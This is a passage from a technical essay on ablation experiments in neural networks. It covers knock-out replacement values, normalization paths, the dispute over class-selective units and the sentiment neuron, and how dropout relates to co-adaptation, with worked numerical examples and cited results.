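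The choice of replacement values also affects claims about circuits, the small sets of parts that researchers believe are enough for a task. The standard test knocks out everything outside the circuit and checks whether the network can still do the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that, when whole parts were knocked out, a known circuit for the names task scored systematically lower with resampled values than with averages. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages. Researchers who made different choices might have settled on a different circuit.

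Repeating the experiment with a second replacement value is a sensible precaution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for its main results, then repeats the experiment with averages. Researchers can also use the different values to damage the same part by different amounts.

### Activity that training never produced

Like a shuffled column of data, a knock-out can give the later layers combinations that never occurred in training.

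Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping the values of single units between inputs almost unavoidably creates activity the network doesn't produce on its own. Suppose the joint activity of two units never leaves a circle of radius 1. One input produces (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. With enough swaps, the same happens for every shape except a box lined up with the units' axes.

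Unfamiliar activity can switch on parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a layer of four units that feeds three others, whose total output decides between two classes. One of the three adds the first two units, subtracts the last two and outputs the result if it is positive, which it never is on natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to the second class's two inputs moves both into the first class, but for one of them the change works only through the normally silent unit. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses this difference to tell the classes apart.

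An ordinary knock-out has a similar effect in this network. The third of the four units outputs 1 on every input, so it carries no information. Setting its output to zero switches on the silent unit for both inputs of the first class and raises their scores from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 1.5. Replacing the third unit's output with its average changes nothing.

Unfamiliar activity isn't always harmful. If the next layer's weights exactly cancel a change, that layer's output stays the same. Li and Janson point out that the other units in a layer nearly determine the value of any one unit, so almost every knock-out produces a combination that never occurred in training. For this reason, they don't count unfamiliarity as a distortion in itself. They also note that even a replacement that looks perfectly natural can make the network treat one input as another.

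Comparing a knock-out with knock-outs of random parts helps separate a specific effect from general disruption. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on completing a repeated list of four words. On examples not used to choose the heads, zeroing any of the five most important heads reduced the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads. But the difference between the five heads' effect on copying and their effect on arithmetic was not reliably larger than the same difference for random heads (*p* = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat), so some of the damage may have been general.

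Huang also found that the replacement can be made in the wrong place. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Some existing code zeroed one head's slice after this step, when each slice already contained contributions from all 12 heads. The measured effects had a correlation of 0.057 with those of zeroing heads before the mixing, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

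No replacement is neutral for every part of every network. Training with dropout can make zero work as a signal that a unit is missing, but it produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to understand.

### When the part contains a shared path

A better replacement value does not help if removing the part also removes something the rest of the network could have obtained another way. Tian's sequence-labelling networks are an example.

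The task was to label each of 4,096 positions along a chromosome by which of two populations it came from. Neighbouring positions usually have the same origin, and each position gives only weak evidence, so a network needs to combine evidence from many positions. Tian used nine convolutional blocks, each of which spans a wider gap than the one before. The convolutions cover 9 positions with only the first block and 2,049 with all nine. Each block's output is added to its input, so removing a block passes the input on unchanged. Tian describes this as needing no replacement value, though it has the same effect as setting the block's output to zero.

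Each block also contains normalization layers. These subtract an average *μ* from each activity *x* and divide by a standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = *γ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*

where *γ* and *β* are learned constants. If *μ* and *σ* come from the whole sequence, every position affects every other through them. Take four positions with activities (0, 0, 2, 2). The average and the standard deviation are both 1, so with *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0 the outputs are (−1, −1, 1, 1). If the last activity becomes 6, the outputs become (−0.82, −0.82, 0, 1.63). The first three outputs have changed even though their own inputs have not, and no convolution was involved.

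Any single distant position has a tiny effect. In Tian's network, each average covers 32,768 numbers, and changing one of them has about 0.003% of the effect that a position's own activity has on its output. But the effects of all the other activities add up to exactly the size of the direct effect, with the opposite sign, because adding the same amount to every activity leaves every output unchanged.

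This path gives each position a rough estimate of the share of the sequence that belongs to each population. When origins rarely change along the sequence, a network needs almost nothing else, because most sequences have the same label from end to end. Tian calculated that a predictor with only this share beats chance by about 1/√(2*πn*), where *n* is the expected number of label changes per sequence. The formula holds when *n* is at least about 3; for smaller *n*, the advantage has to be computed exactly. On artificial data with very few changes, a network whose convolutions covered only 9 positions reached an accuracy of 0.967 with normalization along the sequence, far above the 0.548 limit given earlier for 9 positions alone.

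Tian then removed every block but the first, which gave the two ratios mentioned earlier. On simulated genomes, knocking out the blocks lowered accuracy by 0.3511 and retraining without them lowered it by 0.0423, averaged over five levels of difficulty, for a ratio of 8.3. On sequences assembled from real human chromosomes in the 1000 Genomes collection, the losses were 0.2919 and 0.0181, for a ratio of 16.1. Tian's explanation is that the removed blocks take their normalization layers with them, which cuts part of the path, and the remaining weights cannot make up for it because they were fitted to the old arrangement. A network trained without the blocks learns to get the same summary from the normalization layers it still has.

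Tian tested this by changing only the normalization and keeping the task, the rest of the architecture, the data and the random seeds the same. These results are for one level of difficulty.

| Normalization | Statistics calculated over | *K* | *R* | *K*/*R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| Per position | Channels at one position | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
| Batch | Batch and sequence in training, fixed constants in testing | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
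| Instance | Sequence | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Group | Channels and sequence | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

The ratio is 1.1 to 1.3 when no statistic spans the sequence at test time, and 9.1 to 9.8 when one does. Batch normalization is a useful check because it computes statistics from the sequence during training but replaces them with constants afterwards. Its ratio is close to those of the networks with no path.

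The table is strong evidence about why *K* and *R* differ. *K* barely changes from row to row, but *R* falls by almost nine-tenths when the path is available, so the control shows that the path lets a retrained network do without the blocks. It is less direct evidence that the knock-out reduced accuracy so much because it cut the path, since the networks without a path lost just as much accuracy. The networks with a path may have learned to depend on the blocks' wide reach when the summary would have been enough. On either reading, all five trained networks needed the blocks, but two of the five architectures could do without them when retrained.

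The effect of task difficulty also differed between the two experiments. For this comparison, Tian removed only the blocks with the widest gaps and measured the share of the network's accuracy above chance that remained. After knock-outs, that share fell from 79% on the easiest data to 28% on the hardest, so networks seemed to rely much more on long-range blocks when the task was hard. After retraining without them, it fell only from 97% to 90%.

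Each of these measurements used three random seeds, and Tian regards the shares from the knock-outs as rough orders of magnitude. The ratio of 16.1 is especially uncertain because it divides by a small number. On real chromosomes, the drop in performance after retraining without the part was 0.0181, with a standard deviation of 0.0105. Raising or lowering that drop by one standard deviation changes the ratio to about 10 or about 38. The real data also came from a single chromosome and one pair of populations.

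The effect requires statistics calculated along the sequence from the current input at test time, and Tian found these in only two of thirteen published models for labelling sequences. Transformers usually normalize each token separately, so they don't calculate these statistics. The effect also fades as labels change more often within a sequence, and it had almost disappeared at about ten changes.

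Tian recommends repeating the attribution on a network trained with per-position normalization, which takes one extra training run, and distrusting the original figure if the conclusion changes. When the removed part contains normalization along the sequence, Tian considers retraining the better measurement if it is feasible. But Tian declines to rank the two designs in general because they "answer different questions", and considers the knock-out the right experiment when it removes only the intended part.

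## Single units and the dispute over selective neurons

Image networks usually develop some units that respond far more to one class of image than to the rest. These selective units attract researchers who want to explain networks, because a description like "this unit detects waterfalls" is easy to understand. But the network may not need them. Several groups tested this by knocking out units and got conflicting results. In 2020, two researchers instead trained networks in a way that discouraged selective units from forming.

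### Measuring selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience. Take a unit's average activity on each class of image. Let *μ*_max be the highest of these averages and *μ*_rest the average over all the other classes. The class selectivity index is

SI = (*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest)

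For a feature map, activity is first averaged over the whole map. If a unit averages 6 on pictures of cats and 2 on the other nine classes, its selectivity index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average for every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

A unit with a low index can still be informative. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for five of the ten classes and 0 for the other five. Its index is only 0.38, but its output always halves the number of possible classes, which is one bit of information. A unit that outputs 1 for cats and 0 for everything else has an index of 1 but provides only 0.47 bits on average, because on nine images out of ten it rules out only cats. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the index. They repeated their analysis with mutual information, the number of bits a unit's activity provides about the class,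 and got similar results.

### Knocking out units singly and in groups

Morcos and colleagues studied a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. They knocked out units by setting their outputs to zero. On CIFAR-10 they also tried replacing the outputs with their averages, which did more damage than zeros, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2. One possible reason is that these units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, so the later layers had often received zeros in training.

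Besides single units, they knocked out random sets of increasing size and plotted accuracy against the number of units removed. They first used this to compare networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had memorised their training data. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a network could fit them only by storing the answers for individual images. Accuracy on the training images started near 100% in every network but fell faster in those trained on shuffled labels. Adding random noise to all the units gave the same result, so the difference was not confined to single-unit directions. They explain this by proposing that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random knock-out is more likely to remove something the network uses.

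The pattern also held for networks with correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random start, the order of their training data and their learning rate, the five that did best on new images withstood knock-outs better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks, the area under the knock-out curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.)

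Morcos and colleagues then asked whether the most selective units mattered most. On the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in test loss after its knock-out was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so knocking out a more selective unit tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, selective units did no more damage than unselective ones when knocked out. They suggested that networks might perform well without selective units, and that such units might even be harmful.

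Part of the negative correlation could come from depth. In these networks, units in later layers were more selective, and knock-outs in earlier layers did more damage. For example, two units in an early layer might have selectivity indices of 0.1 and 0.2 and knock-out damage of 5 and 6, while two units in a late layer have indices of 0.5 and 0.6 and damage of 1 and 2. Within each layer, knocking out the more selective unit does more damage, yet the rank correlation across all four is −0.6. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, however, they found no positive link. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

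In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained fully connected networks, 35 to 50 for each setting, on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They ranked units by measures of information and selectivity, then knocked out growing groups from the top or the bottom of the ranking. They removed groups because other units often make up for the loss of a single one. When they ranked all the units of a network together, they confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked and removed units one layer at a time, the informative and selective units mattered more, at least in networks whose units output zero for negative sums. They attribute the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group of data disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled, and advise against comparing such measures across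 layers.

The answer may also depend on which layer is tested. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, knocked out units in ten fully trained ResNet-50 networks, testing each of the four groups of layers separately. Removing the most selective units first hurt accuracy more than removing units in random order in the last group, but less in the three earlier groups. Selective units therefore seem to matter most near the output, where the network assigns a class.

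### Small effects overall, large effects on one class

Overall accuracy can also hide what a unit does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, knocked out single units of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, even if accuracy on one class fell to zero, overall accuracy would drop by at most 0.27 points as a result.

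The bed unit was not a rare case. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, knocking out the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten most important units for a given class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference. Some of that gap is expected, because the ten units were chosen by how much damage their removal caused.

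They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. But selectivity was a good guide to the size of the largest accuracy loss on any one class, and it helped predict which class that would be. A simple classifier fitted to the selectivity of units from three trained networks picked the worst-hit class for 38% of the units in two other networks. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

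The largest of 365 measured losses is partly noise, because each class had only 200 test images and even a trivial disturbance would hurt some class by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating a layer's activity so that each new axis was a random mixture of units, setting one axis to zero, and rotating the activity back. Removing a random direction had just as many chances to produce a large loss on some class, but its largest losses were smaller than those from removing single units. This is good evidence that the trained network used particular units for particular classes.

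### The sentiment neuron

A similar dispute concerned text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, which reads text step by step and keeps a running state, on more than 80 million Amazon reviews. The network was trained only to predict the text, but one of its units came to track whether a review was positive or negative. On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, a classifier given only that unit's final value mislabelled 7.70% of reviews, while one given the whole state mislabelled 7.12%. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that this one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

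Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers on the same network's final state, with and without the unit. These are their accuracies on four collections of reviews, in percent.

| Classifier's input | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
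| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points on every collection. The 0.11-point gain on SST is too small to mean anything on a single random split. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most beat the sentiment unit alone on SST. They concluded that the network held a meaningful amount of sentiment information outside the unit.

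Radford and colleagues were right that one unit is nearly enough, and Donnelly and Roegiest were right that a classifier can do without it. On IMDB, a classifier does about as well with the unit alone as with all the other units, so the others must also hold much of the information in that unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment combines the two designs. They left the language model unchanged and retrained only the classifier on top of it. As with Hooker and Mentch's refitted models, their result measures what the unit adds to the other units. It does not measure how much a classifier trained with the unit relied on it, or how much the language model used it to predict text.

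The same distinction helps explain another apparent conflict. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked the units of language and translation models by their importance for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. They set the top-ranked or bottom-ranked units to zero, both in an already trained classifier and in the model itself. According to Amjad and colleagues, knocking out the top-ranked units harmed part-of-speech tagging more than knocking out the bottom-ranked ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, describe this result and Donnelly and Roegiest's as hard to reconcile. But Dalvi and colleagues kept the remaining weights fixed, while Donnelly and Roegiest let the classifier adjust. Redundancy would explain why the harm was large in the first case and small in the second.

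Later work on sentiment has looked beyond single units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of language models a single direction captures most of the sentiment of a text, and that intervening on this direction has an effect both in artificial tasks and on real data. A researcher who tested only single units could miss such a direction. Recent studies still find meaningful units in language models, including some that are specific to one language or sensitive to emotion.

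### Training against selectivity

Morcos, who led the 2018 study, came to think that knock-outs could not settle the question, because the tested network had the unit throughout training and other units may perform the same function.

A knock-out cannot remove a unit's selectivity without also removing everything else the unit does. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's incoming weights predicted how much damage removing it caused, both overall and for the worst-hit class. Units that differ in selectivity may therefore differ in other ways that matter more.

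Leavitt and Morcos's alternative was to retrain without selectivity. The index changes smoothly with the network's weights, so they could add it to the training loss:

loss = −Σ *y*_c log(*ŷ*_c) − *α* · *μ*_SI

*μ*_SI = (1/*L*) Σ_l (1/*U*_l) Σ_u SI_u

The first term is the usual classification loss, summed over classes *c*, where *y*_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*_c is the predicted probability. The second term contains the average selectivity, taken first over the *U*_l units in each layer *l* and then over the *L* layers, so that layers with many units do not dominate. The average leaves out the output layer because a classifier's outputs have to be selective. The second term penalizes selectivity when *α* is negative and rewards it when *α* is positive.

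At *α* = −1, lowering the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, the same amount as raising the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.57. Training therefore lowers selectivity wherever this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the classification loss.

Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and a ResNet20 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained these convolutional networks with 20 random seeds for each value of *α*.

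| Network | Average index without penalty | Reduction in average index | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 3-fold | No reliable change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

The gain in the first row, from 51.57% to 53.60%, is many times larger than the uncertainty in either figure. Rewarding selectivity lowered the ResNet18's accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at *α* = 5. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for these networks to perform well, and that it can make them perform worse.

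### Where else the selectivity could have gone

A network could satisfy the penalty and keep all its selectivity by spreading it across several units. Suppose one unit has an activity of 2 on cats and 1 on dogs, and another has 1 on cats and 2 on dogs. Each has a selectivity index of only 0.33. But the next layer can combine them with weights of 2 and −1, which gives 3 on cats and 0 on dogs and is therefore perfectly selective.

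Leavitt and Morcos ran two checks for this. They first compared the activity of networks using a form of canonical correlation analysis that ignores rotations and similar rearrangements. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, at every penalty strength except the weakest in the ResNet18. If the penalty had only rotated selectivity away from single units, these differences would have been about equal. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the activity, though this does not show that the selectivity was gone.

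In a second, more direct check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. The highest average they found fell as the penalty grew stronger, so selectivity had decreased along mixtures of units as well as along single units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest average hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty has less effect there because these layers are close to the output layer. This result also means that directions in these layers could remain about as selective as before while the units became less selective.

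They call the result of the search an upper bound, but a search can miss the best directions, so the true maximum may be higher. The average can also hide a few highly selective directions among many unselective ones.

The index can also fall when a unit separates cats from other images exactly as well as before. If the unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on other images adds 10 to its output on every image, its index drops from 0.5 to 0.14, even though the next layer can subtract the 10. The second check subtracts each direction's lowest value before calculating the index, so a constant shift cannot explain the drop in selectivity found there.

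### What the penalty can and cannot show

The results are strong evidence that units in ordinary ResNet18 and ResNet20 networks are, on average, more selective than they need to be for the accuracy the networks reach. The evidence comes from convolutional networks that classify small images, and Leavitt and Morcos say it may not extend to other tasks.

The 20-fold reduction is weaker evidence that selectivity can be removed altogether. It lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and a strong penalty may lower accuracy just by competing with the classification loss. The output layer also stayed selective throughout. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity in only the last three layers, the ResNet20 lost accuracy, but penalising it in only the first three had little or no effect. This fits the ResNet-50 knock-outs, where selective units mattered most in the last group of layers.

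An average also gives little information about individual units. The ResNet18 reached an average index of 0.12 without losing accuracy, which could mean that every unit was slightly selective, or equally that 12 units in every 100 were perfectly selective and the rest not at all. The penalty is the same in both cases.

The experiment also doesn't show what a given unit does in an ordinary network. Knocking out the bed unit lowered performance on youth hostels by 23 points in a network that had learned to use it, and training other networks differently does not change that. In their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos suggest that looking at class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. That goes too far as a claim about a particular trained network, which may rely on selective units even if it could have been trained to do without them.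 Someone who wants to know why the network with the bed unit misclassifies youth hostels has good reason to look at that unit.

The penalty also changes more than selectivity. A ResNet18 normally took 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy, but some networks with moderate values of *α* took 51. In a follow-up study, Leavitt and Morcos found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of images, and Ranadive and colleagues report that higher selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks, small changes designed to fool a network. Some of the 2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet could therefore come from a general effect, such as less overfitting, instead of from lower selectivity. Not every change to the loss would have helped, since rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy, but a better test would be to apply a penalty of similar strength to an unrelated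 property of the units.

Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity in the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 rises sharply in the first epoch of training and then falls. In their experiments, a strong penalty on selectivity in those layers (*α* = −20) did lasting damage to accuracy when it applied from the start, but almost no harm when it began after the first epoch. The selective units in those layers of a finished network may therefore be mostly left over from a stage of training that needed them.

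## Co-adaptation and what dropout does to it

In the two-unit network with weights (3, −2), removing unit 1 alone did more damage than removing both units, because unit 2 had learned to correct for unit 1. Units that training has adjusted to correct for one another are *co-adapted*, so each is useful only alongside particular others.

### Co-adaptation, redundancy and ordinary dependence

Co-adaptation and redundancy have opposite effects on how much the loss increases when a unit is knocked out. To tell them apart, a researcher can compare the increase from removing two units together with the sum of the increases from removing each alone. When the two-unit network fits exactly, the sum minus the joint increase is *w*₁² + *w*₂² − (*w*₁ + *w*₂)² = −2*w*₁*w*₂.

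| Trained weights | Sum of separate costs | Cost of removing both | Difference | Relation between the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | 13 | 1 | 12 | Co-adapted |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Independent |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Redundant |

This comparison cannot separate co-adaptation from the ordinary dependence of one layer on another. In a plain stack of layers, removing any one layer destroys the output and removing a second does no further harm, so the damage from removing each layer separately always adds up to more than the damage from removing both. Co-adaptation is a more specific dependence. A layer that merely depends on the one below needs the information that the lower layer carries, and a new upper layer could learn to use the same information. If the two layers are co-adapted, the weights of each suit the peculiarities of the other, and retraining one of them alone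 may not restore the fit.

Co-adaptation inflates *K* because knocking out a unit leaves in place the weights that were correcting for it. Any weights of the form (1 + *c*, −*c*) fit the two-unit task exactly, and *K* for unit 1 is (1 + *c*)², which rises from 1 when *c* is 0 to 100 when *c* is 9. *R* is zero for every *c*, because a network trained without unit 1 has no excess to correct. A large *K* with a small *R* does not prove co-adaptation, because the weights (1, 0) produce the same pattern although unit 2 corrects nothing.

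### The case for dropout

A large network can usually fit a small training set in many ways, most of which do worse on new data than on the training set. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) attributed this to co-adaptation, in which units are tuned to work together on the training examples but may not work together on others. They proposed *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that no unit can depend on particular other units being present.

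Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compare dropout to a theory of why most advanced organisms reproduce sexually. In that theory, sex breaks up sets of genes that work well together, which favours genes that are useful in many combinations. They also compare dropout to conspiracies, and argue that ten plots of five people will probably cause more havoc than one plot of fifty. If a plot needs everyone to do their part, and each person independently does so with probability 0.95, the plot of fifty succeeds about 8% of the time and each plot of five about 77% of the time.

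The algorithm is short:

1. For each training example, keep each hidden unit with probability *p*, often 0.5, and set the outputs of the others to zero.
2. Run the example through this thinned network and calculate how to change the weights of the units that remain.
3. Draw a new random set of units for the next example.
4. After training, use every unit, but multiply its outgoing weights by *p*, so that the next layer receives the same input on average as it did in training.

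Dividing each kept unit's output by *p* during training has the same effect, and the weights need no change afterwards. With *p* = 0.5, a unit whose output is 4 passes on 8 half the time and 0 the other half.

Each thinned network is the full network with a random set of units knocked out by setting their outputs to zero. Applying dropout to the 30 hidden units in Meyes and colleagues' digit network would give about a billion thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights.

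Dropout lowered the error on new data in every field where the two papers tried it. These are error rates in percent.

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), with the same limit on the size of the weights | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 43.48 | 37.20 |
| ImageNet photographs, 2010 competition | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 22.7 | 19.7 |
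| News articles by topic (Reuters) | 31.05 | 29.62 |

The gains are good evidence that dropout reduces overfitting, but they don't show how. To explain that, Srivastava and colleagues rely on pictures of what individual units respond to. They trained two networks with 256 hidden units to reproduce images of digits, one with dropout and one without, and both reproduced new images about equally well. Single units in the ordinary network showed no recognisable pattern, while those in the dropout network seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots.

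Srivastava and colleagues conclude that dropout breaks up co-adaptations. That may be right, but they judged pictures of the features by eye and did not measure how much each unit depended on the others. Dropout also cut the units' average activity from about 2.0 to 0.7, which could itself make the features look cleaner.

### Splitting a network in the middle

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found stronger evidence that co-adaptation exists, without deleting anything from a network, in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 500 ImageNet categories, and it classified 62.5% of new images correctly. They then copied its first *n* layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the layers above from random weights on the same images.

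Yosinski and colleagues copied the lower layers of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained new layers above them. With one or two copied layers, the new network did as well as the original. With three to six it did worse, most clearly with four or five, and with seven it matched the original again. When they trained the copied layers along with the new ones, performance did not drop at any depth. They attribute the drop to "fragile co-adapted features" on neighbouring layers, which the upper layers could not relearn on their own.

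The original upper layers had reached 62.5% on top of exactly these lower layers, so missing information cannot explain the result. Upper weights that good exist, but training from a random start failed to find them. Ordinary dependence between layers would not cause this failure. The experiment also clearly shows the difference between the third and fourth claims about necessity, since a network trained in a particular way did worse even though better weights existed.

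Each network took 9.5 days to train on one graphics processor, so there are only a few runs for each depth. The experiment also cannot distinguish between two explanations for the pattern across depth. Yosinski and colleagues used dropout only in the fully connected layers near the output, where the drop in performance was small or absent, so dropout may have prevented co-adaptation there. They suggest instead that there is less to relearn near the output.

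The result also matters for recovery training. Researchers who freeze some layers while the rest recover may measure a higher *F* than if every layer could adjust, partly because the frozen layers are still fitted to weights that no longer exist.

### Dropout in the two-unit network

Suppose we train the two-unit network with dropout at *p* = 0.5, doubling the output of each unit we keep. Each input then passes through one of four equally likely networks.

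| Units kept | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x* | (1 − 2*w*₁ − 2*w*₂)² |
| Unit 1 | 2*w*₁*x* | (1 − 2*w*₁)² |
| Unit 2 | 2*w*₂*x* | (1 − 2*w*₂)² |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

The average of the four errors is

(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)² + *w*₁² + *w*₂²

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two are a penalty that dropout adds. At any exact fit the first term is zero, knocking out unit 1 alone raises the loss by *w*₁², and knocking out unit 2 alone raises it by *w*₂², so the penalty is the sum of these two increases. It is 13 for (3, −2), 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for the even split. For other values of *p*, the penalty is the same sum multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*, so dropping a tenth of the units instead of half divides it by nine.

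The average loss is lowest at *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1/3, where the intact network outputs 2*x*/3 and has a loss of 1/9. Knocking out one unit raises the loss to 4/9, so *K* is 1/3. This is far below the values of 1 and 9 for unit 1 in (1, 0) and (3, −2), but slightly above the 0.25 of the exact fit with equal weights, because dropout has also shrunk the weights. Doubling the surviving unit's output, as training did, returns the network's output to 2*x*/3 and the loss to 1/9.

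With more copies of the signal, the ordinary knock-out also does little damage. For *n* identical units, dropout gives each a weight of 1/(*n* + 1), and removing one raises the loss by 3/(*n* + 1)², or about 0.007 with 20 units.

Dropout affects retraining as well. A single unit trained with dropout learns a weight of 1/2 and has a loss of 1/4, so *R* is about 0.14 instead of zero. The results of the two experiments are comparable only if both use the same training recipe.

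Dropout trains a network to perform well with units removed, so a low *K* may reflect how the network was trained more than how much the task needs the information the unit carries. In the dropout network, for example, removing both units still raises the loss by 8/9. Comparing *K* between two models can therefore mislead if they were trained with different dropout rates.

### Protection up to the trained fraction

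How far dropout protects a network against losing units depends on how the network achieves that protection. Srivastava and colleagues expected that a network would not simply make many copies of each unit, because copying is an inefficient way to guard against random losses. Morcos and colleagues thought that a network with spare capacity might do so, in which case it would have reason to make only as many copies as the dropout rate required.

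If a signal has three copies and dropout removes 30% of units, all three copies disappear together only 2.7% of the time. Knocking out half the units removes all three 12.5% of the time, and knocking out 80% removes them about half the time.

Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks to classify digits, using dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30% and either correct or randomly shuffled labels. They then knocked out more and more units at random. Every network kept nearly all its training accuracy until the fraction of units knocked out reached its dropout rate. Past that point, accuracy soon began to fall in the networks trained on shuffled labels, while those trained on correct labels held up much better, and about equally well whatever their dropout rate.

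Dropout therefore protected the memorising networks only up to the amount of damage used in training. The other networks' robustness beyond that amount must come mostly from something other than dropout, since it did not vary with the dropout rate. Copying remains a plausible explanation, but the experiment measured accuracy and did not test for copies.

Batch normalization, which never removes a unit, also made networks more robust to knock-outs. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalization and four without, and knocked out feature maps in ten random orders. The networks with batch normalization kept substantially more of their accuracy. Their feature maps were also much less selective for single classes, yet carried more information about class overall. The results show that a choice made only to help training can change the outcome of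 later knock-outs, but they can't be used to rank batch normalization against dropout, because the dropout experiments used different networks and data.

### Dropout as a weight penalty

A rival account needs no talk of co-adaptation. The penalty in the two-unit example, *w*₁² + *w*₂², is the same as weight decay, a standard method that discourages large weights. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that this holds for linear regression in general, once each input has been rescaled to a common size. For logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, they derived an approximate penalty on each weight *β*_j:

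½ · *δ*/(1 − *δ*) · Σ_i *p*_i(1 − *p*_i) *x*_ij² *β*_j²

Here *δ* is the dropout rate, *x*_ij is the value of input *j* in example *i*, and *p*_i is the predicted probability for that example. An input that is usually zero adds little to the sum, so it can have a large weight under dropout if it leads to confident predictions when it is nonzero. In a simulation with 50 rare, useful inputs among 1,000 useless ones, a model trained with dropout correctly classified 73% of the examples containing a useful input, compared with 66% for one trained with weight decay. Wager and colleagues note that dropout favours rare inputs that are positively co-adapted with others. This fits poorly with the original argument that dropout reduces co-adaptation.

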